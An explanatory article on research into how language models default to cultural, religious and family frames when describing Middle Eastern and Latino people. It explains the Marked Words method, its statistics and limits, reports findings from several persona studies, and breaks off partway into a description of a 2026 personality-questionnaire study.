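# How language models portray Middle Eastern and Latino people through culture, religion, food, music and family

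## What does it mean to say that culture is a model's default frame?

A description has a cultural frame if it presents someone mainly through heritage, religion, tradition, food, music or family, rather than through what is individual about them. The frame is a default if it appears when nobody asked for it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to use this frame when a user asks them to describe a Middle Eastern or Latino person, whereas their descriptions of White people tend to focus on work, hobbies and temperament.

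Two short self-descriptions show the contrast. Both are inventions, not the output of any model. A Latina accountant:

> I am a proud Latina and an accountant. I grew up in a big, close family where Sunday meant my grandmother's tamales and music in the kitchen. My heritage taught me the value of hard work, and I bring that discipline to every set of books.

A White accountant:

> I am an accountant at a mid-sized firm. I like a ledger that balances the first time, and I am impatient with clients who lose their receipts. I go cycling most weekends, and I have been trying to learn the banjo for about a year, without success.

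Each text has 46 words. In the Latina accountant's, about thirty of them describe her ethnicity, family and heritage, and even her discipline is presented as coming from her heritage. The White accountant's text covers a firm, a taste for tidy ledgers, a short temper about receipts and two hobbies. A reader could call one of those hobbies cultural, since the banjo has a long history in American folk music, but the text presents it only as something the accountant is bad at, not as heritage.

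The Latina accountant's description is plausible and not insulting, and many real accountants would say it fits them. One such text is evidence of very little, but the pattern matters when it appears in hundreds of texts about one group and rarely in texts about another.

### How a model comes to describe anyone

A language model takes a prompt, which is the text a user supplies, and computes what is likely to come next, one word or part of a word at a time. It learns to do this from examples, not from rules that programmers write about what accountants or Latinas are like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that developers run very large amounts of data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it whenever it makes a mistake. A model trained on enough Romantic English poetry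 can then produce new poems in that style. In the same way, a model can pick up writers' habits for introducing a Latina character.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. With pre-training alone, a model continues an insult about as readily as a compliment. In preference tuning, which comes later, people or other models rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the favoured ones more likely. This pushes the model towards whatever raters find helpful and polite. Both stages could contribute to a warm paragraph about a grandmother's kitchen.

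Researchers study this mostly through personas, texts in which a model describes, or speaks as, an imagined person. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) collected 2,700 of them from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared several prompt wordings on five openly available models. Some prompts assigned a role ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some asked the model to think of such a woman, some used an interview format, and some gave only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

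Prompts like these name the group but give no job, town, age or interests, so the model has to fill in a whole person from one or two facts. Writing about being Latina would be a fair response to a prompt that says little else about the character if models treated every label that way. But the prompt for a White man has the same form, and one White man whom GPT-4 described for Cheng and colleagues talked about remembering his sunscreen. People use the labels differently in ordinary English, even though they are grammatically alike.

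Linguists call this difference markedness, a term first used for grammar. The plural "cats" is the marked form because it adds an ending to the singular "cat". Later scholars applied the idea to social groups. A reporter who writes "a Latina accountant" but just "an accountant" for her White colleague treats Latinas as a marked group, one that departs from the norm and so needs naming. White people are then the unmarked group, which readers assume when the reporter names none. Cheng and colleagues treated White as the unmarked group because they were studying English-language models, and earlier research had found whiteness to be the unstated default in web text. They note that the meaning of such categories depends on context. A newspaper in Mexico City, for example, has no need to call an accountant Mexican.

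A stereotype is a trait widely associated with a group and applied to its members regardless of what each person is like. Someone who assumes that an Egyptian colleague prays five times a day is relying on a stereotype, even if the guess is right. Some stereotypes sound like praise, such as the common one that Latinos are "family-oriented".

Essentialism is the belief that members of a group share a fixed underlying nature that explains what they are like. The remark "She is good with clients" becomes essentialist if the speaker adds "because Latinas are warm," since that credits the woman's skill to her group rather than to her.

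### Frequency, priority and explanation

Saying that culture is a model's default frame can mean three things. The weakest claim is that culture comes up more often in descriptions of Latino or Middle Eastern people than in descriptions of White people. A stronger claim is that culture comes before individual traits, so that a reader learns about a person's heritage first and their individual traits later, if at all. The strongest claim is that the text uses culture to explain what the person does.

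The description of the invented Latina accountant fits all three. It includes tamales, kitchen music and heritage, while her colleague's includes nothing comparable. "Proud Latina" comes before "accountant", and the description attributes her work ethic to what her heritage taught her.

In longer texts, the frequency of cultural details may not show whether culture has priority. For example, a profile might spend four paragraphs on an auditor's half-marathons, her struggles with her software and her dislike of small talk, then end with one on her cousins, her church and her aunt's cooking. Cultural details are frequent there, but they don't have priority. Another profile might make only one cultural remark, that she argues for sport like everyone from her part of the world, which is why clients fear her. That sentence would add little to a count of cultural words, yet it attributes her whole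 manner to her origin.

Most studies measure how often words appear, whatever they go on to conclude. Cheng and colleagues looked for marked words, meaning words significantly more frequent in personas of a marked group than in personas of the unmarked one. Several groups' lists included words such as "culture" and "heritage", and the researchers read this as agreeing with earlier findings that people in marked groups are defined primarily by their relationship to their demographic identity. Lutz and colleagues likewise call demographic identity the "primary frame" for non-White groups, but they report the share of self-descriptions containing words such as "heritage" or "culture". That share counts a self-description that mentions heritage once, in its last line, the same as one that discusses nothing else, so it doesn't measure whether heritage is the primary frame in either.

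In short texts, frequency supports the stronger claim of priority fairly well, because space is scarce. Cheng and colleagues capped GPT-4's personas at 150 tokens (the words or pieces of words a model processes), or roughly a hundred words, so a persona that repeatedly mentions tradition has little room for anything else. The inference weakens as texts get longer. Frequency can't settle the other stronger claim, explanation, because a reader has to look at the sentences themselves to see whether heritage is a detail or a cause. Lutz and colleagues warn against interpreting such counts without reading the texts.

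### What the two labels cover

"Hispanic" and "Latino" are ethnic labels that apply to people of any race. The US government, whose categories many of these studies borrow, first standardised them in 1977, with four races and a separate entry for Hispanic origin (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). According to Pew Research Center's *Who is Hispanic?*, about 11.9 million Hispanics identified as White alone in 2024, 1.7 million as American Indian or Alaska Native, 1.2 million as Black and 23.4 million as "some other race". Another 29.4 million counted as multiracial, largely because of how the Census Bureau codes answers. If a person ticks "White" and writes in "Mexican", the bureau records two races.

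Many Latinos find the split between race and ethnicity unnatural. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of them either reported no race or were classified only as "some other race". This was one of the main reasons the Office of Management and Budget changed its policy. *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), the current federal standard, merges the race and ethnicity questions into one and bars agencies from presenting some categories as races and others as ethnicities. The office calls all the categories socio-political constructs with no biological or genetic meaning.

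The standard defines "Hispanic or Latino" as covering people of Mexican, Cuban, Dominican and other Latin American or Spanish "culture or origin", while its definitions of the other six categories mention only origins. A model that ties the Latino label to culture has therefore not made up the connection. But the definition doesn't specify which culture. A Black Dominican, a recent arrival from Madrid and the daughter of Uruguayans all belong, and the invented accountant's tamales may mean nothing to any of them.

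The boundaries of the category are also uncertain. It officially excludes Brazilians, and the Census Bureau normally recodes those who identify as Hispanic or Latino. In 2020 a processing error left their answers unchanged, so at least 416,000 Brazilians, more than two-thirds of those in the country, were counted as Hispanic or Latino. People whom the definition does include often use other labels. In an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of Hispanic adults said they most often describe themselves by their family's country of origin, 27% by a term such as "Hispanic" or "Latino", and 18% simply as American. Identification also declines across generations. In surveys from 2015 and 2016, nearly all immigrants from Latin America or Spain identified as Hispanic, but only half of people with Hispanic ancestry did so by the fourth generation.

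"Middle Eastern" refers to a region, which official statistics usually group with North Africa, and does not mean the same thing as "Arab." The U.S. Census Bureau's *Lebanese, Iranian and Egyptian Populations Represented Nearly Half of the MENA Population* (2023) describes a category that includes Arabic-speaking groups such as Egyptians and Jordanians, but also Iranians, Israelis, Kurds and Assyrians. Iranians, most of whom are not Arabs, were the largest group among people who gave only one origin in this category in the 2020 census, at about 414,000.

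"Middle Eastern" also doesn't mean Muslim. The label includes Lebanese and Assyrian Christians, Israeli Jews, Druze and Yazidis, and most of the world's Muslims live outside the region. Media scholars had long criticised the use of "Arab", "Middle Eastern" and "Muslim" as interchangeable terms when Cheng and colleagues found that religious words were over-represented in Middle Eastern personas. If a model is given only the phrase "a Middle Eastern woman" and describes her in a headscarf, it has inferred her religion from her region alone.

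This region's boundary is no clearer than that of "Latino". Some members of the public asked the Office of Management and Budget to list Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese under the new category. But in a large Census Bureau test in 2015, most people who identified with those groups did not select the category when it was offered.

Under its 1997 rules, the US government classed people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as White. The 2024 standard gives them a separate category, and agencies have until 28 March 2029 to update existing surveys and forms. A bulletin from the Office of Management and Budget (2026) kept that date but gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian and colleagues, 2026) reports that government surveys still had no such category as of November 2026. It estimates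 the population at 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on whether people are counted by ancestry alone or also by birthplace, language and other clues.

The 2030 census may not have the box either. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the count, though it could still ask about them in other surveys (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). The administration is due to send Congress its list of question topics by 1 April 2027, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

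Millions of Latinos identify as White, and federal surveys still count Iranians and Egyptians as White, yet studies of personas treat "Latino" and "Middle Eastern" as separate from "White". This is defensible because the studies concern how English speakers use these words, and in everyday American usage "a White man" seldom means an Egyptian man. But it limits what the results cover, since a finding about the phrase "a Latina woman" may not hold for a woman who calls herself Cuban American or just American.

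## How can the cultural frame be measured?

Researchers could look for stereotyping by checking a model's texts against a list of known stereotypes or by measuring how hostile the texts sound. Cheng and colleagues did both with their personas and learned little about culture from either. They also developed Marked Words, a method that needs no list and that several later studies have used.

### Stereotype lists and sentiment scores

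The lists came from a 2013 study by the psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau, who collected traits that Americans associate with different groups. Cheng and colleagues calculated what percentage of the words in each Black or White persona were on the list of Black stereotypes, and what percentage were on the White list. They did the same for texts that Black and White Americans wrote from the same prompt.

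Both models' personas contained more stereotypes than the human texts. As one would expect, GPT-4 used more words from the Black list in Black personas and more from the White list in White ones. But GPT-3.5 used more words from the Black list in its White personas than in its Black ones.

The models' choice of words explains this odd result. Eleven words on the lists, including "criminal", "lazy" and "uneducated", never appeared in the generated personas. The models used only the favourable ones, such as "tall" and "athletic", and GPT-3.5 also applied those to White men. GPT-4 described a Black woman's hair as a crown passed down from generations of strong Black women, the kind of phrase that Cheng and colleagues say a list of traits fails to capture.

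Such lists can detect some stereotypes. When the researchers used lists for other groups, GPT-3.5's Middle Eastern personas had the highest rate of Middle Eastern stereotypes. But a list covers only what its compilers thought to include, and lists of traits are a poor fit for the cultural frame because details such as a grandmother's kitchen aren't traits.

Sentiment scores can miss stereotypes expressed in neutral or positive words. Cheng and colleagues used VADER, a program that rates texts from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93. The words that Marked Words singled out averaged 0.05, close to neutral, and none was negative. A program like this would not flag the invented Latina accountant, who is described as proud, disciplined and close to her family.

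### Marked Words, step by step

The procedure starts with two sets of texts, one about a marked group and one about the unmarked group. Cheng and colleagues wrote six prompts and sampled 15 answers to each for every combination of ethnicity and gender. This gave them 270 Latino and 270 White personas from each model. They then compared how often each word appeared in the two sets.

Simple comparisons of word use between groups can be misleading. The statistics for making them come from political science, where Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, tried several ways of finding the words that set Democrats apart from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. When they subtracted one party's rate of use from the other's, very common words came out on top, such as "to" for Democrats and "the" for Republicans. When they used ratios, rare words ranked highly instead. "Bankruptcy"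 became one of the most Democratic words on abortion because Democrats had used it and Republicans never had.

Their solution keeps the ratios but makes them more cautious and takes account of how uncertain each one is. It uses a word's odds, meaning the number of times the word appears divided by the number of times any other word does. The log-odds difference between two sets of texts is

$$\delta=\log\frac{y_1+\alpha}{n_1+\alpha_0-y_1-\alpha}-\log\frac{y_2+\alpha}{n_2+\alpha_0-y_2-\alpha}$$

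Here $y_1$ is the word's count in the texts about the marked group and $n_1$ is the total number of words in those texts, while $y_2$ and $n_2$ are the same figures for the unmarked group. The remaining symbols describe the informative Dirichlet prior, which estimates how common each word is in general. It works like background text in which the word appears $\alpha$ times out of $\alpha_0$ words. Cheng and colleagues used the other texts in their dataset as this background. Adding it to both groups' counts pulls the word's two frequencies closer together, so a few stray uses can't produce a huge difference.

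Suppose that "heritage" appears 60 times in 10,000 words about Latinos, 5 times in 10,000 words about White people and 10 times in a prior of 10,000 words. Adding the prior's counts to each group's counts gives odds of 70 to 19,930 in the texts about Latinos and 15 to 19,985 in those about White people. The natural logarithms of these odds are about −5.65 and −7.19, so the log-odds difference is about 1.54. This means the odds are about 4.7 times as high in the texts about Latinos. Without the prior, they would be about 12 times as high.

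The next step is to divide this difference by its standard error, which measures how much it could vary by chance:

$$z=\frac{\delta}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_1+\alpha}+\frac{1}{y_2+\alpha}}$$

For "heritage", the standard error is the square root of 1/70 + 1/15, or about 0.28, and z is about 5.4. Cheng and colleagues keep every word with a z above 1.96, so "heritage" would be a marked word.

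A rare word can have a high ratio and still not pass, because its standard error is large. If "tamales" appears three times in the Latino texts, never in the White ones and once in the prior, its log-odds difference is 1.39, almost as large as that of "heritage". But its standard error is 1.12, so z is only 1.2. Common words can fail because the ratio is too small. If "with" appears 130 times in the Latino texts, 100 times in the White ones and 110 times in the prior, z is only about 1.4, despite the difference of 30 occurrences.

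For combined groups, such as Latina women, Cheng and colleagues compare the group's personas with all White personas and with all male personas, and keep only the words that distinguish the group in both comparisons. This isolates what is particular to Latina women, but it can hide the cultural frame. Four-fifths of the male personas describe Asian, Black, Latino or Middle Eastern men, so a word that is common in texts about all these groups may not stand out in the comparison with men. That is probably why "heritage" is on both models' lists for Latinos in general but on neither list for Latina women.

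Later studies have set the prior differently. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), which examines caste and religion in generated stories, pools all the stories to form the prior. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) treats the prior as a probability, which adds less than one occurrence to each word's count. With a prior probability of 0.001 for "heritage", the log-odds difference in the example would rise from 1.54 to 2.49, while z would stay at about 5.4. The size of a log-odds difference therefore depends heavily on the prior and isn't comparable across studies that use different priors.

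### Classifiers, diversity and theme shares

Marked Words examines one word at a time, while a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, can use all the words at once. Cheng and colleagues trained a common type, a support vector machine, to decide whether a persona belonged to a particular group. They first deleted pronouns and any words that name a gender, race or ethnicity, so that the program couldn't rely on words like "Latina". They trained it on 80% of the personas and tested it on the rest. On average, it was right 96% of the time for GPT-4's personas and 92% for GPT-3.5's.

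For the combined groups, these figures are less impressive than they look. If all 15 groups are equally common, a program that always answers "not a Latina woman" will be right 93% of the time, unless the researchers use equal numbers of Latina women and others. A program that always answers "no" for one of five equally common ethnicities will be right only 80% of the time.

A classifier also detects any kind of difference, not only a cultural one. When Lutz and colleagues used one on the self-descriptions in their study, accuracy was above 90% for every group, and White and male personas were slightly easier to recognise than others. A classifier can identify a group from words such as "beer" and "stubble" just as well as from "heritage". Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers to pick out distinctive words, because a classifier predicts the group from the words, while researchers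 already know the group and want to learn how it affects the words. Still, the classifier supported the Marked Words results, since the words it relied on most overlapped substantially with the marked words.

Semantic diversity measures how much a model's texts about a group differ in meaning. Lutz and colleagues used a separate model to convert each self-description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. They then averaged the distance between every pair of texts for the same group and type of prompt. If a hundred descriptions of Latina women all feature a grandmother who cooks, the average distance will be small.

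Unlike Marked Words, this measure doesn't need an unmarked group, because it compares each group's texts only with one another. But it doesn't show what the texts have in common. A hundred descriptions of accountants who all love tidy ledgers would score as low as a hundred descriptions of accountants who all love their grandmother's tamales.

The easiest measure to interpret is the share of texts that contain a theme. Lutz and colleagues, for example, reported the share that mention heritage or culture. The result depends on which words researchers count and which groups they compare. Lutz and colleagues took the words from their lists of marked words and calculated the share only for non-White personas, to see which prompts lowered it. Without a figure for White personas, we can't tell from this share how much more often the theme comes up for non-White personas than for White ones.

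They also used the number of marked words as a score, with a higher number meaning that a group's texts differ more from those about the unmarked group. The score partly depends on the amount of text, because more text makes small differences easier to detect. Self-descriptions had between 4 and 16 more marked words than short social media bios, depending on the model, and length may explain some of that difference.

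### Where Marked Words can mislead

The cutoff of 1.96 suits a researcher who tests only one word. Even if there were no real differences, about one word in 40 would pass as marked by chance, or 50 in a vocabulary of 2,000. The prior reduces this number by pulling scores towards zero, by an amount that depends on the prior's size. In *Measuring Keyness*, the linguist Stephanie Evert warns that researchers who compare word frequencies often ignore this problem and get many false positives.

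A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of words tested. For 2,000 words, this raises the cutoff for z to about 4.2, which "heritage" would still pass in the invented example. A word with a z of 2.1 would fail and deserves little weight on its own. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which applies the method to feedback on students' essays, takes the simpler precaution of requiring a word to occur at least 30 times. This removes flukes among rare words but not among common ones.

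The standard error has a weakness too, because it treats every word as a separate observation even though a writer who has used a word once is likely to use it again. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from a collection of British fiction, in which male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times. A standard test on the word counts put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below 0.0001. But all 408 uses came from one text, and a test that treated whole texts as the observations put the probability at 0.44.

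The problem is smaller for personas, because a hundred-word text can't contain 408 mentions of heritage. But a persona that mentions heritage four times still counts as much as four personas that each mention it once. Evert recommends counting the texts that contain a word instead of its occurrences. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, proposes a permutation test, which shuffles the material between the two groups many times and checks how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. Shuffling whole personas would remove the assumption that words are independent.

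Another limitation is that researchers must decide in advance which group is the norm. Cheng and colleagues, who acknowledge this, chose White, so their lists show how Latino personas differ from White ones, not what Latino personas are like. If a model began using the word "heritage" as often in White personas as in Latino ones, the word could drop off the Latino list even if the Latino personas stayed the same. Comparing Latino and Middle Eastern personas could also hide the theme of heritage if it is equally common in both.

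Marked words are also not always stereotypes, as Lutz and colleagues point out. One of the marked words for Asian personas in the earlier study was "an", presumably because English speakers write "an Asian woman" but "a White woman". The Spanish word "que" was a marked word for Hispanic men in Lutz and colleagues' results, which included some answers in Spanish. A model's switch to Spanish after an English prompt may be revealing, but "que" itself is not a stereotype. Even "heritage" is counted the same way whether a woman says hers means little to her or that she is proud of it.

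The method can also miss a theme. A model might write "heritage", "roots" and "ancestors" in different personas, and each word could fall short of the cutoff even if nearly every persona mentions the subject. Grouping related words before counting would help, but researchers would then have to choose the groups, and Marked Words was meant to avoid word lists chosen by researchers.

Finally, a statistically significant difference can be small. Suppose that "culture" appears 660 times in a million words about Latinos and 550 times in a million words about White people, with the same prior count as "heritage" had. Its z would be about 3.1, well above the cutoff, so "culture" would count as a marked word for Latinos. But if each persona is a hundred words long, at most 6.6% of the Latino personas would contain the word, compared with at most 5.5% of the White ones.

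## What do models write when asked to describe a Middle Eastern or Latino person?

In the personas that Cheng and colleagues collected, Middle Eastern people tended to be religious and to wear traditional clothes, while Latino people tended to be proud, passionate and fond of dancing. The personas covered 15 groups: men, women and nonbinary people who were Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern or White. GPT-3.5 wrote half of them in December 2022 and GPT-4 wrote the other half in May 2023, so the results are dated, but later researchers have built on them.

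The researchers also tried their prompts on ChatGPT, which sometimes refused to describe a group at all. The table lists some of the words that set each group's personas apart. For Middle Eastern and Latino people, it leaves out words about skin, hair and eyes, and words such as "Latina" that only repeat the label.

| Group | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, hijab, traditional, religious, culture, faith, desert, marketplace | religion, prayer, faith, traditions, family, village, elders, challenges |
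| Latino | heritage, family, music, dancing, passionate, proud, vibrant, roots | heritage, tightknit, music, salsa, cooking, soccer, bilingual, proud |
| White | blue, fair, blonde, pale, freckles, hazel, rosy, sunburn | hiking, fishing, golf, gym, finance, marketing, college, kids |

GPT-4 described everyone's looks, with words such as "olive" for Middle Eastern people and "caramel" for Latinos, but only the non-White lists also include words about faith, family or tradition. Its words for White people are nearly all about skin, hair and eyes, and none are about hobbies or jobs. The contrast between culture and ordinary life is clearer in ChatGPT's lists, where White people fish, play golf and work in finance. ChatGPT's White list also includes "midwest", "middleclass" and "privilege", so it did sometimes give White people a social background.

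Two of the published examples show how much the portraits could differ. GPT-3.5 described a White man who walks his dog, jogs in the park and plays the guitar in the evenings. GPT-4 described a Middle Eastern nonbinary person who wears eyeliner as a nod to ancient Egyptian royalty and has hair that moves like desert sand.

One of the six prompts came close to asking for stereotypes. It told the model to convince readers that a member of the group had written the text, without naming the group. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they found that the top words did not differ significantly between prompts, so this prompt alone probably doesn't explain the lists.

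### Faith for one group, family and music for the other

Lutz and colleagues found similar themes in 2025 in their five models: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, two sizes of OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's Gemma 3. They kept the same 15 groups, with "Hispanic" in place of "Latino". For every group they used nine types of prompt in two wordings each, and collected 100 answers to each combination. That makes 27,000 self-descriptions per model, plus as many social media bios. These were the most frequent marked words in the self-descriptions:

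| Group | Top ten words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern women | rich, heritage, faith, traditions, women, warmth, modernity, deeply, independent, tradition |
| Middle Eastern men | hospitality, faith, arabic, region, ancient, rich, heritage, strong, muslim, middle |
| Hispanic women | latina, vibrant, proud, spanish, heritage, warm, american, latin, mujer, mi |
| Hispanic men | latin, proud, american, spanish, family, la, salsa, mi, hombre, que |
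| White women | blonde, long, wavy, yoga, slender, curly, approachable, fair, olive, blue |
| White men | short, outdoor, feet, straightforward, blue, starting, stubble, computer, beer, honesty |

The lists pool all five models, so a word can rank high even if only some of them overuse it. Still, the words for white men describe temperament ("straightforward", "honesty") and things they like or use, while the words for Middle Eastern men, apart from "strong", mostly describe where they come from and what people there are supposed to be like.

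Religion is the main difference between the Middle Eastern and Latino portraits. "Faith" is in the top ten words for both Middle Eastern men and women, and "muslim" is also in the top ten for men. No religious word is in the top ten for Hispanic people of any gender, or on any of the 2023 lists for Latinos from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Yet the Catholic Church has shaped Latin America for five centuries, and a Mexican grandmother with a rosary is a familiar image. The models seem to connect religion with the Middle East in particular, not with every group whose culture they emphasise.

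The models describe Latino people in terms of family, music and dancing, and sometimes food. GPT-3.5's list includes "food", and ChatGPT's includes "cooking" and "dishes". "Salsa" could mean a dance, a kind of music or a sauce, and a word count doesn't distinguish between them. None of the Middle Eastern lists has a word for food or music, even though the newer models describe Middle Eastern people as hospitable.

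The two portraits overlap, and both include heritage. "Family" is on the Middle Eastern lists from GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, and the newer models use "warmth" for Middle Eastern women much as they use "warm" for Hispanic women.

Models often describe Middle Eastern people with words such as "ancient", "desert", "village" and "elders", which place them somewhere old and far away. That setting doesn't fit someone living in Michigan, for example. The words for Latinos are more about energy, such as "vibrant", "lively" and "passionate". Cheng and colleagues connect the Middle Eastern words with Orientalism, a romanticised picture of the East as the opposite of the West. They connect the words for Latina women with tropicalism, a trope of brown skin, bright colours and rhythmic music.

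### What changes with gender

The 2023 personas of Middle Eastern women were largely about clothes. The words that distinguished them in GPT-4's texts included "hijab", "abaya" (a long, loose robe), "modest", "modesty" and "covered". For Latina women they included "curves", "curvaceous", "rhythm" and "cascades", which usually describes hair when applied to a person. In GPT-3.5's personas, "spicy" was one of the words that the researchers' classifier relied on most to recognise Latina women. Both sets of personas describe the woman's body, whether covered or on display, more than what she does or thinks.

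In the 2025 lists, the top ten words for Middle Eastern women no longer include any garments, and those for Hispanic women no longer mention curves, though White women are still "blonde" and "slender". The models may have improved, but the two studies also used different prompts. Half of Cheng and colleagues' prompts asked for a description of someone from the outside, which invites details about her figure and clothes. Lutz and colleagues asked how the person would describe herself. We can't tell how much of the change comes from the models without running the same prompts on both sets.

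"Independent" appears in both studies. In GPT-3.5's personas it was a marked word only for women, and the classifier relied on it for Middle Eastern women in particular. Two years later it was again in the top ten for Middle Eastern women. Cheng and colleagues call this an anti-stereotype, because contradicting the belief that these women are dependent also brings that belief up. They compare it to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that people in conversation should say only what is relevant. If a manager calls one accountant "honest" and says nothing about the others' honesty, clients will wonder why it needed saying. They suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias produced such words, but couldn't check because the company hadn't published its methods.

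In portraits of nonbinary people, gender replaces much of the cultural description found in the other portraits. "Identity" is the top word for both Hispanic and Middle Eastern nonbinary people in the 2025 lists, and both lists include "gender" and "binary". The Middle Eastern list still has cultural words, with "heritage" in second place and "tapestry" lower down.

### How similar the descriptions are

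In most of the models that Lutz and colleagues tested, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas varied less from one another than White personas did, and their wording differed more from that of White personas.

After allowing for gender, task and type of prompt, the researchers found more marked words for Hispanic personas than for White ones in four of the five models. The difference ranged from about 3 words in the smaller Llama to 14 in Gemma. Middle Eastern personas had significantly more in three models, by 2 to 4 words. Semantic diversity was lower for Hispanic personas in all five models and for Middle Eastern personas in four. These drops were modest, at most about 0.03 against baseline values of 0.30 to 0.51.

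Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were the least diverse on average, but not in every model. In the smaller OLMo model, for example, Asian and Black personas were slightly less diverse than Hispanic ones.

Bigger models did not do better. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Gemma 3, with 27 billion, had the most marked words and the least diverse texts overall. The smallest model, OLMo 2 with 7 billion, did best. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the larger OLMo, with 32 billion parameters, is bigger than Gemma and still did much better. Training data or preference tuning may matter more, though the study wasn't designed to separate these causes.

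*Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) provides older evidence of sameness. In July 2023, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each. The texts described African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women in 13 formats, including biographies, funny stories and social media profiles. The researchers then compared the embeddings of every pair of texts that answered the same prompt.

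Texts about Hispanic Americans were 0.18 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans, which is a small gap. If the similarity scores roughly follow bell curves, a random pair of texts about Hispanic Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 55% of the time. The gaps for African and Asian Americans were larger, at 0.33 and 0.31, so the two studies' results differ on which groups the models portray as most uniform. The studies used different models, prompts and text lengths, any of which could explain this.

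Texts about Hispanic women were clearly more alike than texts about Hispanic men. This gender gap was larger than in any other group in the study, and the main analysis found no such gap among White Americans.

To find out where the similarity came from, Lee and colleagues sorted the texts by topic. The model wrote about hardship more often for the three minority groups, but this explained only part of the similarity. The minority texts were still more alike when the researchers compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other topics. The study had no Middle Eastern group. The researchers guess that texts about smaller groups like this one might be even more uniform, since a model's training data probably contains fewer examples of them.

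### Answers in Spanish

Lutz and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, but the models sometimes answered in another language when the persona was Hispanic. The paper puts the rate at up to 10.5% for Hispanic personas and at most 0.8% for every other ethnic group. The 10.5% matches the average across all models and types of prompt, and the differences behind it are enormous. This table shows the share of Hispanic self-descriptions that weren't in English:

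| Model | Prompts like "You are a Hispanic woman" | Prompts like "Think of a Hispanic woman" | Average of all nine prompt types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 74.2% | 9.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31.0% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 72.2% | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.5% | 69.5% | 15.5% |

The averages are much lower than most other figures because some types of prompt, such as those that gave only a title and surname, produced almost no Spanish. With the plain label "Hispanic", the larger OLMo answered in a language other than English nearly every time the prompt began with "Think of". The same model did well on marked words and diversity, so good results on those measures don't rule out other kinds of stereotyping.

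The figures probably understate how much Spanish the models wrote. Many answers mixed English and Spanish, like a bio that included the phrase "Coffee, libros, y buena vibra" (coffee, books and good vibes). The researchers' software assigned each text to its most probable language, so a mostly English text with some Spanish would count as English.

Lutz and colleagues interpret the switching as an example of the perpetual foreigner stereotype, the assumption that members of a minority are foreigners no matter where they were born or how long their families have lived in the country. If an interviewer in Ohio asks a Latina accountant in English to describe herself, she will normally reply in English, even if she speaks Spanish at home.

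The models probably switched to Spanish partly because the word "Hispanic" refers to Spain and the Spanish language. The prompt "You are a Hispanic woman" also gives no location for the woman. "Middle Eastern" names no language, which may be why the models hardly ever answered in Arabic, Persian or Turkish. If they simply treated minorities as foreigners, one might expect some answers in those languages too. The link with Spanish doesn't make the Spanish answers appropriate, since the user wrote in English and may not be able to read them.

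### Jobs, temper and poverty

Spanish also affected which jobs a model suggested. In *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to suggest jobs for people or to complete sentences such as "The Latino man worked as a". Annotators judged an answer biased if the job matched some part of the person's identity. They judged 65.8% of answers biased for prompts with "Latino", 49.4% for prompts with "white" and 48.2% for prompts with no race.

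Those last two figures are high because many of the prompts also gave a religion, gender or sexuality, and a job could match any of these, so the breakdown is more informative. Jobs in translation or languages made up 14.6% of the answers for Latinos but only 0.6% of those for White people. A separate category, jobs that annotators judged to reflect a racial stereotype, made up 12.5% of the answers for Latinos and 5.8% of those for White people. One suggestion for a Latino man was "farm laborer".

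Only one person annotated each answer, and the annotators were English speakers living in Western Europe, who may not know every American stereotype. The language figures are the most reliable part of the result, because recognising a translation job takes little judgement. The study didn't test "Middle Eastern", but it included Muslims as a religious group, and one job it records for an Asian Muslim is teaching at a madrasa, an Islamic school.

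More recent studies have looked at traits instead of cultural words. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to personas from three small models: GPT-5-nano, Ministral 14B and Qwen 3.5 9B. The prompts stated each persona's race, gender, age and income. The personas rated themselves on statements such as "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with me". Their ratings added up to an aggression score between 29 and 145.

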